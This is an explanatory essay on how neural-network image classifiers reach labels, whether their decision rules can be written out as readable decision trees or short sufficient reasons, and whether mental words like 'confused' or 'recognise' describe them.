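# Whether neural-network image classifiers have readable decision criteria, and whether they "think" or get "confused"

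## How an image classifier reaches a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "shovel". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants come from training on example pictures, not from a programmer. Banks have used them to read handwritten digits on cheques, and researchers have trained them to detect tumours in brain scans. People disagree about whether anyone can state the criteria such a network uses to pick labels, and whether words like "think" and "confused" describe it.

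Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, show a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled "shovel". Saying that the network was "confused" describes the same event as saying that the function returned the wrong label, but it also suggests that the network errs as a person does. A confused person usually hesitates, may notice the confusion, and mixes up things that look alike to other people too. Someone who expects all this of a classifier will rely on it in the wrong situations. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, argues that users do expect classifiers to share the nature of human intelligence, and that this mismatch makes it harder to use them well.

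The flat description leaves out why the label was "shovel" and not "teapot". According to Fel and colleagues, the parts of the picture that contributed most were the dirt, which is common in training photographs of shovels, and the astronaut's trousers, which the network processed much like the ski pants people wear to clear snow. Some people would call this pattern a reason. The researchers themselves use mental words, describing where the model "looks" and what it "sees". Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, who collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong, likewise write in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) that a model "may confuse" metal with sundials.

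Which description is better depends partly on what happens between the picture and the label.

### From pixels to raw scores

A colour photograph reaches the program as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An 800 by 600 pixel picture is therefore 1.44 million numbers. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) call the difference between those numbers and the word "cat" the semantic gap. Moving the camera slightly changes all the pixels, even though the picture still shows the same cat.

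The simplest way across the gap is a weighted sum: multiply each pixel by a constant (a weight), add up the results, add an offset, and do this once per label with different weights. Li and colleagues work an example with three labels and a picture of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the offset is 1.1, so the cat score is

$$0.2 \times 56 - 0.5 \times 231 + 0.1 \times 24 + 2.0 \times 2 + 1.1 = -96.8.$$

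Other weights give a score of 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship". (The slide lists 61.95 for "ship" because it leaves out the offset of −1.2.) The classifier picks the label with the highest score, which is "dog".

A neural network computes many such sums in units arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Before passing a sum to the next layer, the network applies one more operation to it, most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a unit whose weighted sum is −3 outputs 0.

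This looks too trivial to matter, but stacking achieves nothing without it. If one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, the two together multiply by six, which a single layer could have done. The same holds for weighted sums of any size, and Krishna and Kusupati (2023) tell their students that a network without the extra operation is just "a linear classifier again". With ReLU, a unit contributes to the scores for one picture and contributes nothing for another, so the weights that count differ from picture to picture. (One can unroll all these on-off cases into an exactly equivalent decision tree, though an enormous one.)

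Image networks usually reduce the number of weights they need by using convolution, in which each unit covers only a small patch, say three pixels by three, and the network applies the same few weights at every position in the picture. Stanford's course page runs a small network of this kind in the browser, with 17 layers, ten possible labels and about 7,000 weights. AlexNet, whose win in a 2012 labelling contest set off the current interest in the method, had 60 million weights, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

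The numbers that units pass along are the network's features, which are properties of the image that the network computes and uses, whether or not people have a word for them. Plaat describes the layers as a hierarchy of increasingly abstract features and adds that pictures made from the inner layers are not easy to interpret.

### From raw scores to one label

The last layer produces one raw score per label. Raw scores can be negative or in the hundreds, so a final step called softmax puts them on a common scale. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total:

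$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the raw scores for "cat", "dog" and "ship" are 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives softmax scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which are all positive and sum to one. The program returns "cat" because it has the highest score.

Softmax doesn't change the order of the labels, so the label with the highest raw score always comes first. Its results depend only on the gaps between raw scores, so 102, 101 and 100 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as 2, 1 and 0. The results always sum to one across the listed labels, whatever the picture shows. The standard ImageNet list, on which researchers train most networks like ResNet-50, has 1,000 labels. "Astronaut" is not among them, so a network limited to that list must give a photo of an astronaut a wrong label.

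The formula guarantees that the scores have the form of probabilities, but it doesn't establish how often the network is right. People often read 0.67 as "67% sure", but one has to measure whether the network is right about two times in three when it outputs that score.

### Where the weights come from

In supervised learning, the usual method, people assemble a large set of pictures, each with its correct label, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. In the cycle Plaat describes, the weights start as small random numbers. The program passes a picture through the network (the forward pass), compares the result with the correct label, and works back through the layers to adjust the weights (the backward pass).

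The comparison produces a single number, the loss, which is large when the output is bad. Stanford's *Image Classification* (2025) defines it for softmax as the negative logarithm of the correct label's score. In the example above, if the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.40. If it shows a ship, the loss is −ln 0.09, or about 2.41. An untrained network with ten labels scores each one at roughly 0.1, so its loss starts near 2.3.

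Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. At the last layer, the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is that label's softmax score, minus one if the label is correct. If the picture shows a ship, the slopes are 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and −0.91 for "ship". A small step that lowers the loss therefore raises the ship score, and lowers the cat score more than the dog score. The procedure passes these corrections back layer by layer, adjusts every weight slightly, and moves on to more pictures, usually going through the whole set many times. Afterwards people test the network on pictures they held back from training, often a tenth of the collection.

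This procedure doesn't specify which features the network should use. The network can learn any feature that lowers the loss, which is presumably how dirt came to count towards the label "shovel".

A person might write a program to sort parcels that prints "large" if the weight is over two kilograms. Anyone who can read the code can state that condition, apply it and argue with it. Krishna (2026) asks students whether one could write an image classifier as a normal software function like this, and answers that there is "no obvious way" to do it for cats, unlike for sorting a list of numbers. Researchers used to write image classifiers partly by hand. Plaat recounts how they picked out lines, circles and angles, wrote a small program to detect each, and combined the detectors in a decision tree. Every test in the tree had a name, but the work was slow and did not carry over well to new subjects.

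A neural network has source code too, and it is short. Plaat prints a version of LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten digits, in about twenty lines. They list the layers in order, from weighted sums and ReLU through to softmax. The code contains no description of a loop, a vertical stroke, or anything else that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. The same code could sort ten kinds of clothing if the network were trained on different pictures. Whatever separates the digits is in the weights, of which there are about 1.26 million, based on the dimensions in the code.

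### Correct labels and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a different way of setting weights. The system tries an output and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Based Learning on Classification Task Could Yield Better Generalization* (2020) describes training a classifier this way. The network picks a label at random, using the softmax scores as probabilities, and the procedure adjusts the weights based on the reward or penalty for that label. In supervised training, the adjustment is based on the correct label, regardless of which label the network would have returned.

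Hardly anyone does this, though, as the same paper notes. Most image classifiers are supervised, so "deep reinforcement learning classifier" is usually a misnomer. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. The mistake is easy to make because both fields use the same kinds of network and, as Plaat notes, many advances in deep reinforcement learning began in supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2022), a survey, found that classification is hard to frame as a control problem. Most of the work it covered used rewards to tune an ordinary classifier or supply its inputs. Only two papers, both by the same authors, used a reward-trained system as the classifier, and according to the survey, its advantage on very small training sets still needed confirming.

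A few image classifiers are trained by reward instead of supervised learning. *Deep reinforcement learning with automated label extraction from clinical reports* (2021) trained a network this way to sort three-dimensional brain scans into those with and without a tumour, and reports 92% accuracy, compared with 66% for a supervised network. With so few studies of this kind, it is hard to know how far the result generalizes.

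Researchers do routinely use reward to train visual networks in two other settings, one of which is game playing. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a convolutional network on the raw pixels of video games. The network closely resembles an image classifier, but it estimates future reward instead of naming what is in the picture. The agent uses these estimates to choose a move.

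The other kind of training is the fine-tuning of vision-language models, which are large networks that take in pictures and text and produce text. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, fine-tuned such models to classify images by rewarding answers that matched the correct label. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) applies the same technique to telling apart closely similar categories. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) concludes that the technique is at least worth trying wherever a program can check the answer, but warns that learning stalls when all the model's attempts earn the same reward. In these classification tasks, people still have to supply the correct labels because the program needs them to compute the reward, so the two kinds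 of training differ less here than their names suggest.

### Three senses of "readable"

The claim that a network's decision criteria are not human-readable can mean that nobody can write them down exactly, that nobody could apply them by hand, or that they do not use concepts people have. A criterion can be readable in one of these senses but not in another.

If the claim is that a network's decision criteria cannot be stated exactly, it is false of every network described above. The weights and the order of operations determine the label for any picture, and anyone with the file can print them. Hill makes this point in *Bigger than a Blackbox* by calling deep learning a "number-crunching white box". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Deep networks lack algorithmic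 transparency in the earlier sense used by Lipton (2016) in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which requires understanding the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

A stricter test is whether a person could do every calculation by hand in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. The four-pixel classifier passes because it needs only twelve multiplications. AlexNet fails because of its size. At one multiplication a second, using each of its 60 million weights just once would take nearly two years of nonstop work, and convolution uses many of them repeatedly. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can fail for the same reason, and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than either.

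One demand on a readable criterion is that it be stated in familiar concepts. Lipton's example is a node in a medical decision tree that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Hill doubts that we should expect a unit in a dog classifier to stand for "wet nose" in the same way. People may not recognise dogs by the features they list either, and might instead be going by the gait or the tilt of the head. This is a good argument against assuming that a network's features match human ones, but finding out whether they do requires experiments.

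A readable criterion, in the sense that matters to a doctor or a judge, has to be short enough to apply, use terms the person already has, and determine the label. The four-pixel classifier and the explanation of the Moon photograph each meet only some of these requirements. The classifier's rule is exact and simple enough to work out by hand, but "minus 0.5 times the second pixel" doesn't correspond to anything people mean by "cat". The explanation of the Moon photograph, "dirt and ski pants", is in plain words, but nobody could use those words alone to predict which other pictures ResNet-50 would label "shovel".

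Some disputes about whether people understand neural networks come from different senses of "understand". The computer scientist Matt Welsh stated that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", and Hill replied that we know exactly how deep learning works. Both can be right, because Hill means that the arithmetic can be inspected, while Welsh's remark holds if understanding requires an explanation in concepts that people already use.

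## Why the exact decision rule can be written out but not read

The equivalent decision tree mentioned earlier illustrates Hill's side of that disagreement. The answer to each test in the tree determines which test comes next, until a branch ends in a label. The tree contains all the network's criteria, but for a photograph classifier it is usually far too large to work through by hand, and its tests rarely match anything people have words for.

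### A network with two pixels

Take two grey pixels, x₁ and x₂, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. They feed two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

The program adds h₁ and h₂ and returns "edge" if the total exceeds 0.5 and "no edge" otherwise. Pixels of 0.9 and 0.2 give h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0, so the label is "edge". Pixels of 0.3 and 0.6 give h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.3, so the label is "no edge".

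A unit is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" when ReLU outputs zero instead. The list of which units are on for a given input is the activation pattern. Two units allow four patterns, but here one of them never occurs, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The other three give this tree:

- If x₁ − x₂ > 0, only h₁ is on and the total is x₁ − x₂. The label is "edge" if x₁ − x₂ > 0.5, and "no edge" if not.
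- Otherwise, if x₂ − x₁ > 0, only h₂ is on and the total is x₂ − x₁. The label is "edge" if x₂ − x₁ > 0.5, and "no edge" if not.
- Otherwise the pixels are equal, both units are off, the total is 0 and the label is "no edge".

The first two branches are mirror images, so the whole tree reduces to the rule that the label is "edge" if the pixels differ by more than 0.5. That criterion is exact, anyone can apply it, and "differ" is an ordinary idea. But the conversion produced only the tree, and a person still had to notice the symmetry and recognise it as a difference.

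### One formula for each activation pattern

The total in the example is always a weighted sum of the pixels, but the pattern determines which sum. The same is true of larger networks. For any fixed set of active units, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the layers collapse into a single weighted sum, just as layers without ReLU do. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear because it consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

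For a network with one layer of units between input and output (a hidden layer), the formula is

$$\text{output} = W_1 D\,(W_0 x + b_0) + b_1,$$

where x is the list of inputs, W₀ and W₁ are tables of weights, b₀ and b₁ are offsets, and D is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. In the two-pixel network the offsets are zero. With h₁ on and h₂ off, the weights multiply out to

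$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is x₁ − x₂ again. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, give the version for any number of layers, which they credit to Sudjianto and colleagues.

To turn the network into a decision tree, one tests its units one at a time, starting with the first layer. Each test checks whether the unit's weighted sum is positive, and the weights depend on the earlier answers. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) gives an example with two inputs and two units. The first test is whether x₁ − x₂ + 1 is at least zero. If it isn't, the second unit's sum is −4x₁ + x₂ + 4. If it is, the sum is −3x₂ + 8, which doesn't depend on x₁.

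Most of the other parts of an image classifier fit this scheme. Convolution is a weighted sum in which most of the weights are zero. Softmax doesn't change which label scores highest, so a branch can end by comparing raw scores, and the difference between two weighted sums is another weighted sum. But flat pieces can only approximate a smooth curve such as the sigmoid, which some networks use in place of ReLU. Villani and McBurney also show that if a layer multiplies two sets of outputs together, the formula for each pattern is no longer a weighted sum. The attention layers in many recent image models do this, so the exact tree described here does not cover them.

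### How the equivalence was established

Researchers reached this result in stages. Lee and Jaakkola studied networks built on top of a ReLU network, whose output depends only on the activation pattern. They proved that every such network is equivalent to a decision tree with weighted-sum tests, and the reverse. In 2020 Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass published an algorithm that converts ordinary ReLU classifiers exactly into equivalent decision trees. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022), Aytekin made the broadest claim, that any neural network has an equivalent tree.

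Villani and McBurney then formally proved Aytekin's observations for ReLU networks in which information flows only from input to output. They showed that each of these networks has a decision tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) thought the earlier work still had gaps, for instance in how it treated offsets. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, they wrote out a derivation that includes offsets, convolution and pooling (keeping only the largest of several neighbouring outputs).

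Researchers differ on how much the tree helps people understand the network. Villani and McBurney write that it lets us "fully comprehend the global behaviour" of the network, which is fair for the two-pixel case. In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) built a prototype that derives such trees to make networks more transparent, yet they describe the decision paths of deep networks as usually beyond human comprehension. Decision trees got their reputation for being readable from small trees in which each test uses one familiar quantity.

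### What happens at the size of a photograph

Each unit is either on or off, so n units allow at most 2ⁿ patterns. A network with 300 units is tiny by current standards, but it allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

Far fewer patterns may occur. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer draws a straight line across the plane, with "on" on one side and "off" on the other. 300 lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 pieces, so a single layer of 300 units fed by two pixels has at most that many patterns, rather than 10⁹⁰. But this reduction disappears once there are at least as many inputs as units. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 inputs.

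The number of pictures also limits the number of patterns. Each picture produces exactly one pattern, so a million photographs can produce at most a million. The tree would still be very large, but a computer might be able to store it.

The individual tests can also be too long to read. A unit in the first convolutional layer might cover a patch of three by three pixels and weigh only 27 numbers. Units in later layers combine many patches, so a test near the end of a branch can weigh all 150,528 inputs. Reading one such test aloud at one number per second would take almost 42 hours. A branch has a test for every unit, so following even one picture through a 300-unit network could involve reading 45 million weights.

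### Building the tree in practice

Monke and colleagues' algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), runs every training example through the network, records which units are on, and creates branches only for the patterns it has recorded. This avoids creating a branch for each of the exponential number of possible patterns. Each node of the tree stores the weights of its test, and each branch ends in the weighted sum that the network computes for that pattern.

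On those examples the tree is exact. The networks and their trees had the same accuracy on every data set, for example 88% at predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. The trees varied enormously in size:

| Task | Features in the data | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of a number | 1 | 12 | 39 |
| Type of wine | 13 | 12 | 68 |
| Species of iris | 4 | 12 | 114 |
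| Acceptability of a car | 6 | 12 | 398 |
| Type of forest cover | 54 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The first row is close to the two-pixel example. The absolute value of x is x if x is positive and −x if it is negative, so a single test is enough. The trained network had learned this function almost perfectly, and the formulas at the ends of the branches had the right slopes, 1 and −1. But the tree had 39 nodes, because it reproduces this network's particular calculation, including its redundant units. An exact tree can therefore be much longer than the shortest description of the same behaviour.

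RENTT is also far faster than the 2020 algorithm. Monke and colleagues timed both on small networks and extrapolated to 10,000 hidden units. They estimate that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while the older method would take around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

These estimates are probably too optimistic for photographs. The timings come from three data sets with between 150 and 1,728 examples, and a tree with at most one branch per example can't grow very fast on so little data. On the forest data set, which has 581,012 examples, the tree for a network with only 96 hidden units needed more than seven million nodes. A million photographs and 10,000 hidden units would allow up to ten billion nodes. If each node stored 150,528 four-byte weights, the tree would take up six million gigabytes. That is an upper limit, since branches share their early nodes.

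Monke and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no image data and that their code handles only networks without convolution, although their mathematics covers convolution. They expect that image tasks may still strain the method. The tree is also exact only for inputs whose patterns appeared in the earlier examples. It has no branch for a new pattern, and adding one requires going back to the original network.

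They also concede that the trees are "too complex to understand" directly, because each test combines many inputs. They therefore summarise the formula at the end of a branch by multiplying each weight by the value of its input, which gives that input's contribution to the output. This can be informative for a table with columns like "age" and "blood pressure", but for a photograph it would give a number for every pixel, much like the heatmaps that other explanation methods produce.

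### Copying a readable tree with a network

In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) asks how well a shallow network (one with a single hidden layer) can imitate a decision tree that tests one input at a time, as in Lipton's blood-pressure example.

Such a tree divides the possible inputs into boxes. Suppose its score is 1 inside a certain box and 0 outside, so it jumps at the walls. The output of a ReLU network can't jump, but it can climb steeply. If it climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, the slope must increase by 10 at the bottom of the climb and decrease by 10 at the top, for a total of 20 units of bending. Over a distance of 0.01, the total is 200, and a perfect jump would need an infinite amount.

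Kumar uses a measure that extends this idea to many inputs and proves that the score of a box-shaped tree is infinitely complex by that measure. There is therefore a limit to how closely a shallow network can match the score if the network's complexity is capped. Blurring the walls of the box makes the score's complexity finite, but the bound Kumar derives for it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

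Matching only the labels is much easier. Kumar constructs a smooth score that is 1 in the box and lower outside it. A program that returns "inside" whenever this score reaches 1 gives the same label as the tree on every input, even though their scores differ considerably near the box's boundary.

This result doesn't contradict the equivalence between networks and trees. Kumar's trees may test only one input at a time, and the difficulty is in making a simple network copy the tree's score, not in making a tree copy the network. But the result matters for anyone who approximates a classifier with a small readable tree and trusts the tree because the labels agree. Two classifiers can agree on every label and still have very different scores, so the tree may be a poor guide to how close a picture was to getting another label.

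### The cost of finding a short reason

A doctor or a judge may not need the whole rule; a short reason for one decision might be enough. Computer scientists call a set of inputs a sufficient reason for a decision if holding those inputs at their present values guarantees the same label, whatever values the other inputs take. For example, forty pixels might be enough to guarantee an image's label, whatever the rest of the picture looks like.

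In the two-pixel network, suppose the pixels are 0.9 and 0.2 and the label is "edge". Neither pixel is a sufficient reason by itself. If the first stays at 0.9, changing the second to 0.8 would change the label to "no edge". But if the first pixel is exactly 0.5, it determines the label by itself, because no value between 0 and 1 differs from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

A sufficient reason always exists, since the whole picture is one, but a short one is hard to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard this is for classifiers that take a list of yes/no values and assign one of two labels. Given a classifier, an input and a number k, the task is to determine whether some set of at most k of the input's values is a sufficient reason.

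For a single weighted sum, the task is easy. An algorithm can rank the inputs by how strongly they push the sum towards the current label, hold the top k fixed, and check whether the remaining inputs could change the label if they all took their least favourable values. This takes polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Finding a small sufficient set is NP-complete for decision trees. One can quickly check whether a proposed set is sufficient, but no known method always finds a small one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

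For ReLU networks, even checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient is hard. A single counterexample shows that it is not, but confirming that it is requires ruling out a counterexample among all combinations of values for the other inputs. Finding a small sufficient set means searching through candidates that each need this check. Barceló and colleagues prove that this task is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Under standard but unproved assumptions, it would remain infeasible even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step.

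Later work showed that the problem remains hard when pixels can take more than two values, as real ones do, or when one accepts a reason that is only fairly short. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that it is just as hard for continuous inputs when the other pixels may vary within a set distance of their present values. If the label only has to stay the same when the other pixels take one fixed value, such as black, the problem is NP-complete, which is easier but still hard.

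They also proved that approximation is hard. When the other pixels may vary, even getting within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs is as hard as that same class, Σ₂ᵖ. For 150,528 inputs the square root is about 388, so if the shortest reason had ten pixels, a method could return thousands and still be within that factor. (The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, so the figure is only an illustration.)

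Simplifying the network helps only if the simplification is drastic. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results, so no two inputs interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) reports that without interactions, the number of checks needed to find a shortest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. If even a small, fixed number of inputs may interact, the problem becomes as hard as for general networks, and the number of checks is exponential in the worst case. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) lists similar hardness results for ensembles of trees.

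These theorems concern the worst case over a whole class of networks, so they don't show that any particular trained classifier is hard to explain. They also concern the shortest reason, and Bassan and colleagues point out that the limits don't directly determine how long approximate methods take in practice. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that interpretability should be defined by how much computation an explanation takes. Even if a computer finds the shortest reason, it might be forty scattered pixels that mean nothing to anyone.

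Converting the network into a tree first does not solve the problem. Checking a reason is quick relative to the size of the tree, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the network. Also, Barceló and colleagues' results are for trees that test one input at a time, whereas the trees derived from networks test weighted sums.

### Size and unfamiliar features

One might reply, in line with Lipton's remark about deep decision trees, that this problem is not unique to neural networks. A tree with seven million nodes would be unreadable even if every test in it were about blood pressure. Nobody can keep a hand-written payroll system of several hundred thousand lines in mind either, and its programmers are regularly surprised by what it does.

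The reply is right about the whole rule, but less convincing about a single decision. If an employee asks why the payroll system deducted a certain amount, a programmer can trace the path the calculation took and find conditions like "works part-time" or "joined after April". There may be many conditions, but each makes sense on its own. In the tree for a photograph classifier, the path for one picture can also be traced, but it consists of tests like "0.013 times the first pixel, minus 0.2 times the second, and so on for another 150,526 terms, is greater than zero", which mean nothing to the person reading them.

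The four-pixel classifier has the same problem, although its rule is short. It is a single weighted sum, and shortest reasons are easier to find for weighted sums than for the other models Barceló and colleagues compared. So size explains part of the difficulty, and the rest comes from tests that don't match features people already know.

The rule might not stay unreadable. "x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 or x₂ − x₁ > 0.5" looks like arbitrary arithmetic until someone points out that it means "the pixels differ by more than 0.5". Some of the long sums inside a real classifier may also have short descriptions that nobody has spotted yet, while others may track patterns that people have no word for. We can't tell which from the weights alone, but experiments that alter pictures and record when the label changes can give some evidence.

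## The case that classifiers apply no concepts and that mental words mislead

In the mid-1990s a graduate student in computer science presented her neural network for spotting tanks behind trees, a project with US defence funding. A fellow student asked whether she knew why it got some answers right and others wrong. She replied, "Not at all. It doesn't think." He recounts the exchange in *Anthropomorphization Cedes Ground to Artificial Intelligence & LLM Ballyhoo* (2025).

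Her answer conflates two claims, that nobody could read the network's tests and that the network did not think. The first doesn't establish the second. The same essay concedes that we may never know why other people believe what they do, yet its author has no doubt that people think. Anyone who denies that classifiers think therefore needs a reason other than their unreadability.

The critics claim that classifiers turn pixel statistics into labels without applying concepts or drawing inferences. They also claim that using words such as "think", "recognise" and "confused" for classifiers therefore misleads listeners. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

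### Labels without concepts

Colin Ashruf, an independent adviser, argues that classifiers apply no concepts in *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (Technology and Society, 2026). When people say that a system "recognises" a face, he writes, it only compares pixels with a reference set and returns the most probable match. This is wrong in detail for the classifiers described so far, which keep only weights after training, not reference pictures. But the error barely weakens his argument, because weighted sums don't look any more like applying a concept than comparing pixels does.

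A better argument is that the network's arithmetic doesn't use the word "shovel." The program finds the highest score and then looks up its position in a list of names. Replacing every name with a random code would not change the arithmetic on any picture. Training, too, uses only the position of the correct label, not its name. A person who has the concept of a shovel can say what shovels are for or use a baking tray as one, while a classifier can only raise or lower its score for "shovel." If a concept is an ability to group things under a category and use that category across tasks, the classifier's output shows at most the grouping. The argument leaves open what the earlier layers compute.

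High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier applies a concept, either. In an encyclopedia entry, the linguist Emily Bender (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) discusses systems that supposedly detect "criminality" in photographs of faces. Such a system can beat chance on a data set that its makers say represents this task. But criminality isn't a visible property of faces, so the system must be using something else that differs between the two sets of pictures, such as the lighting. Saying that it "recognises criminals" credits the classifier with a concept and the faces with a property they don't have. Bender also considers claims that systems have achieved general "visual understanding" unsupported, because they rest on the size of a data set or the variety of its tasks.

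Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, between what a system visibly does and the capacity that people infer from it. The distinction is sound, but it shows only that a good score is not enough to establish a concept, not that the concept is absent. Ashruf also writes that the designers know exactly what the algorithm does and how. Like Hill's similar remark, this is true of the arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out that the network's sums track something a person would call a concept.

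Whether classifiers apply concepts depends largely on what having a concept requires. Ashruf thinks human-like intelligence requires an understanding of meaning based on experience of the world, and probably consciousness and agency too. If concepts require all of these, a program trained on labelled photographs lacks them almost by definition. Experiments could show that some classifiers have concepts if the only requirements are grouping and reuse.

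### From UNDERSTAND to G0034

The claim that mental words mislead goes back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers at the time gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes his complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The researcher has assumed what they were supposed to show, and is the person most likely to be misled by the name. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince someone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

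This is a demand for proof, and it leaves open the possibility that a program might earn the name.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed wishful mnemonics among the fallacies that make people overestimate AI. She extended the idea from names in code to any term for human intelligence used to describe or evaluate programs' behaviour. If researchers call a classifier's labelling test "image recognition", a high score looks like proof that the system recognises things, although nobody has shown that labelling a photograph correctly amounts to recognising what is in it.

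In *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Watson (2019) argues that people vastly overstate how closely neural networks resemble human cognition. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2020) quotes, he concludes that describing machines as thinking, learning and inferring is "at best misleading and at worst downright dangerous".

But Watson sees subtler analogies to human reasoning in three other supervised learning techniques. Lasso penalties push a model to rely on only a few of its inputs. Bagging trains many models on different random samples of the data and pools their answers, and boosting trains models one after another so that each corrects errors made by the previous ones. Watson objects that the usual comparison with people is a poor one, which is easier to defend than rejecting all such comparisons.

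### The categories and the rewordings

Bender and Nanna Inie, who studies how people use technology, want writers to change their vocabulary. In February 2026, they and Peter Zukerman published a longer article in the journal *First Monday*, based on scientific papers, news articles and company blogs. *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises the article's eight categories of human-like wording and the alternatives. The first row below combines two categories.

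| Category | Examples | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition, and products of cognition | "intelligent", "believing", "skills" | "image recognition" becomes "image labeling"; "model mistakes" becomes "model errors"; "shows bias" becomes "reflects bias" |
| Emotion | "struggling", "caring" | Avoid it |
| Communication | "answering", "explaining" | "answer" becomes "output" |
| Agency | "helping", "facilitating" | "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT" |
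| Human roles | "tutor", "assistant" | Describe a tool that people use |
| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphors | "seeing", "consuming" | "the model consumes data" becomes "data is used in setting model weights" |

For image classifiers, "labeling" is clearly a better word than "recognition", because anyone can check whether a program returned a label, and the word assumes nothing about how the program produced it. Other replacements are less exact. The same paper suggests "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence", but a trained classifier ordinarily gives the same scores every time it gets the same picture, and only the form of those scores is probabilistic.

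Bender and Inie also suggest asking what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", since the second suggests that it has skills. Downes, who writes about learning technology, replies that this seems like a small difference. But the difference matters, because a classifier can do well on a test set and still be useless in a hospital whose scanner produces images unlike those in training. Asking what a classifier is good for leads people to consider who is using it and for what.

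### Words for failure

Bender and Inie count words for cognitive failure as human-like wording too, because saying that a system "ignored" something implies that it could have paid attention. For the same reason, "confused" may mislead even when a sceptic uses it only to report that a classifier got something wrong.

On this argument, the sentence "the network was confused by the astronaut" misleads in at least two ways. It implies that the network might have been clear about the astronaut, but a network limited to the standard ImageNet list has no label for astronauts, so it could not have labeled one correctly. It also suggests a passing state, but the network will give the same picture the same wrong label every time until someone changes the weights.

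The argument doesn't work for every failure word, though, because what such a word implies depends on the contrast it brings to mind, and that contrast need not be mental. Programmers say that a search "ignores" capitals when it treats "Cat" and "cat" alike. This implies that someone could have written a search that takes capitals into account, not that the search might have paid attention.

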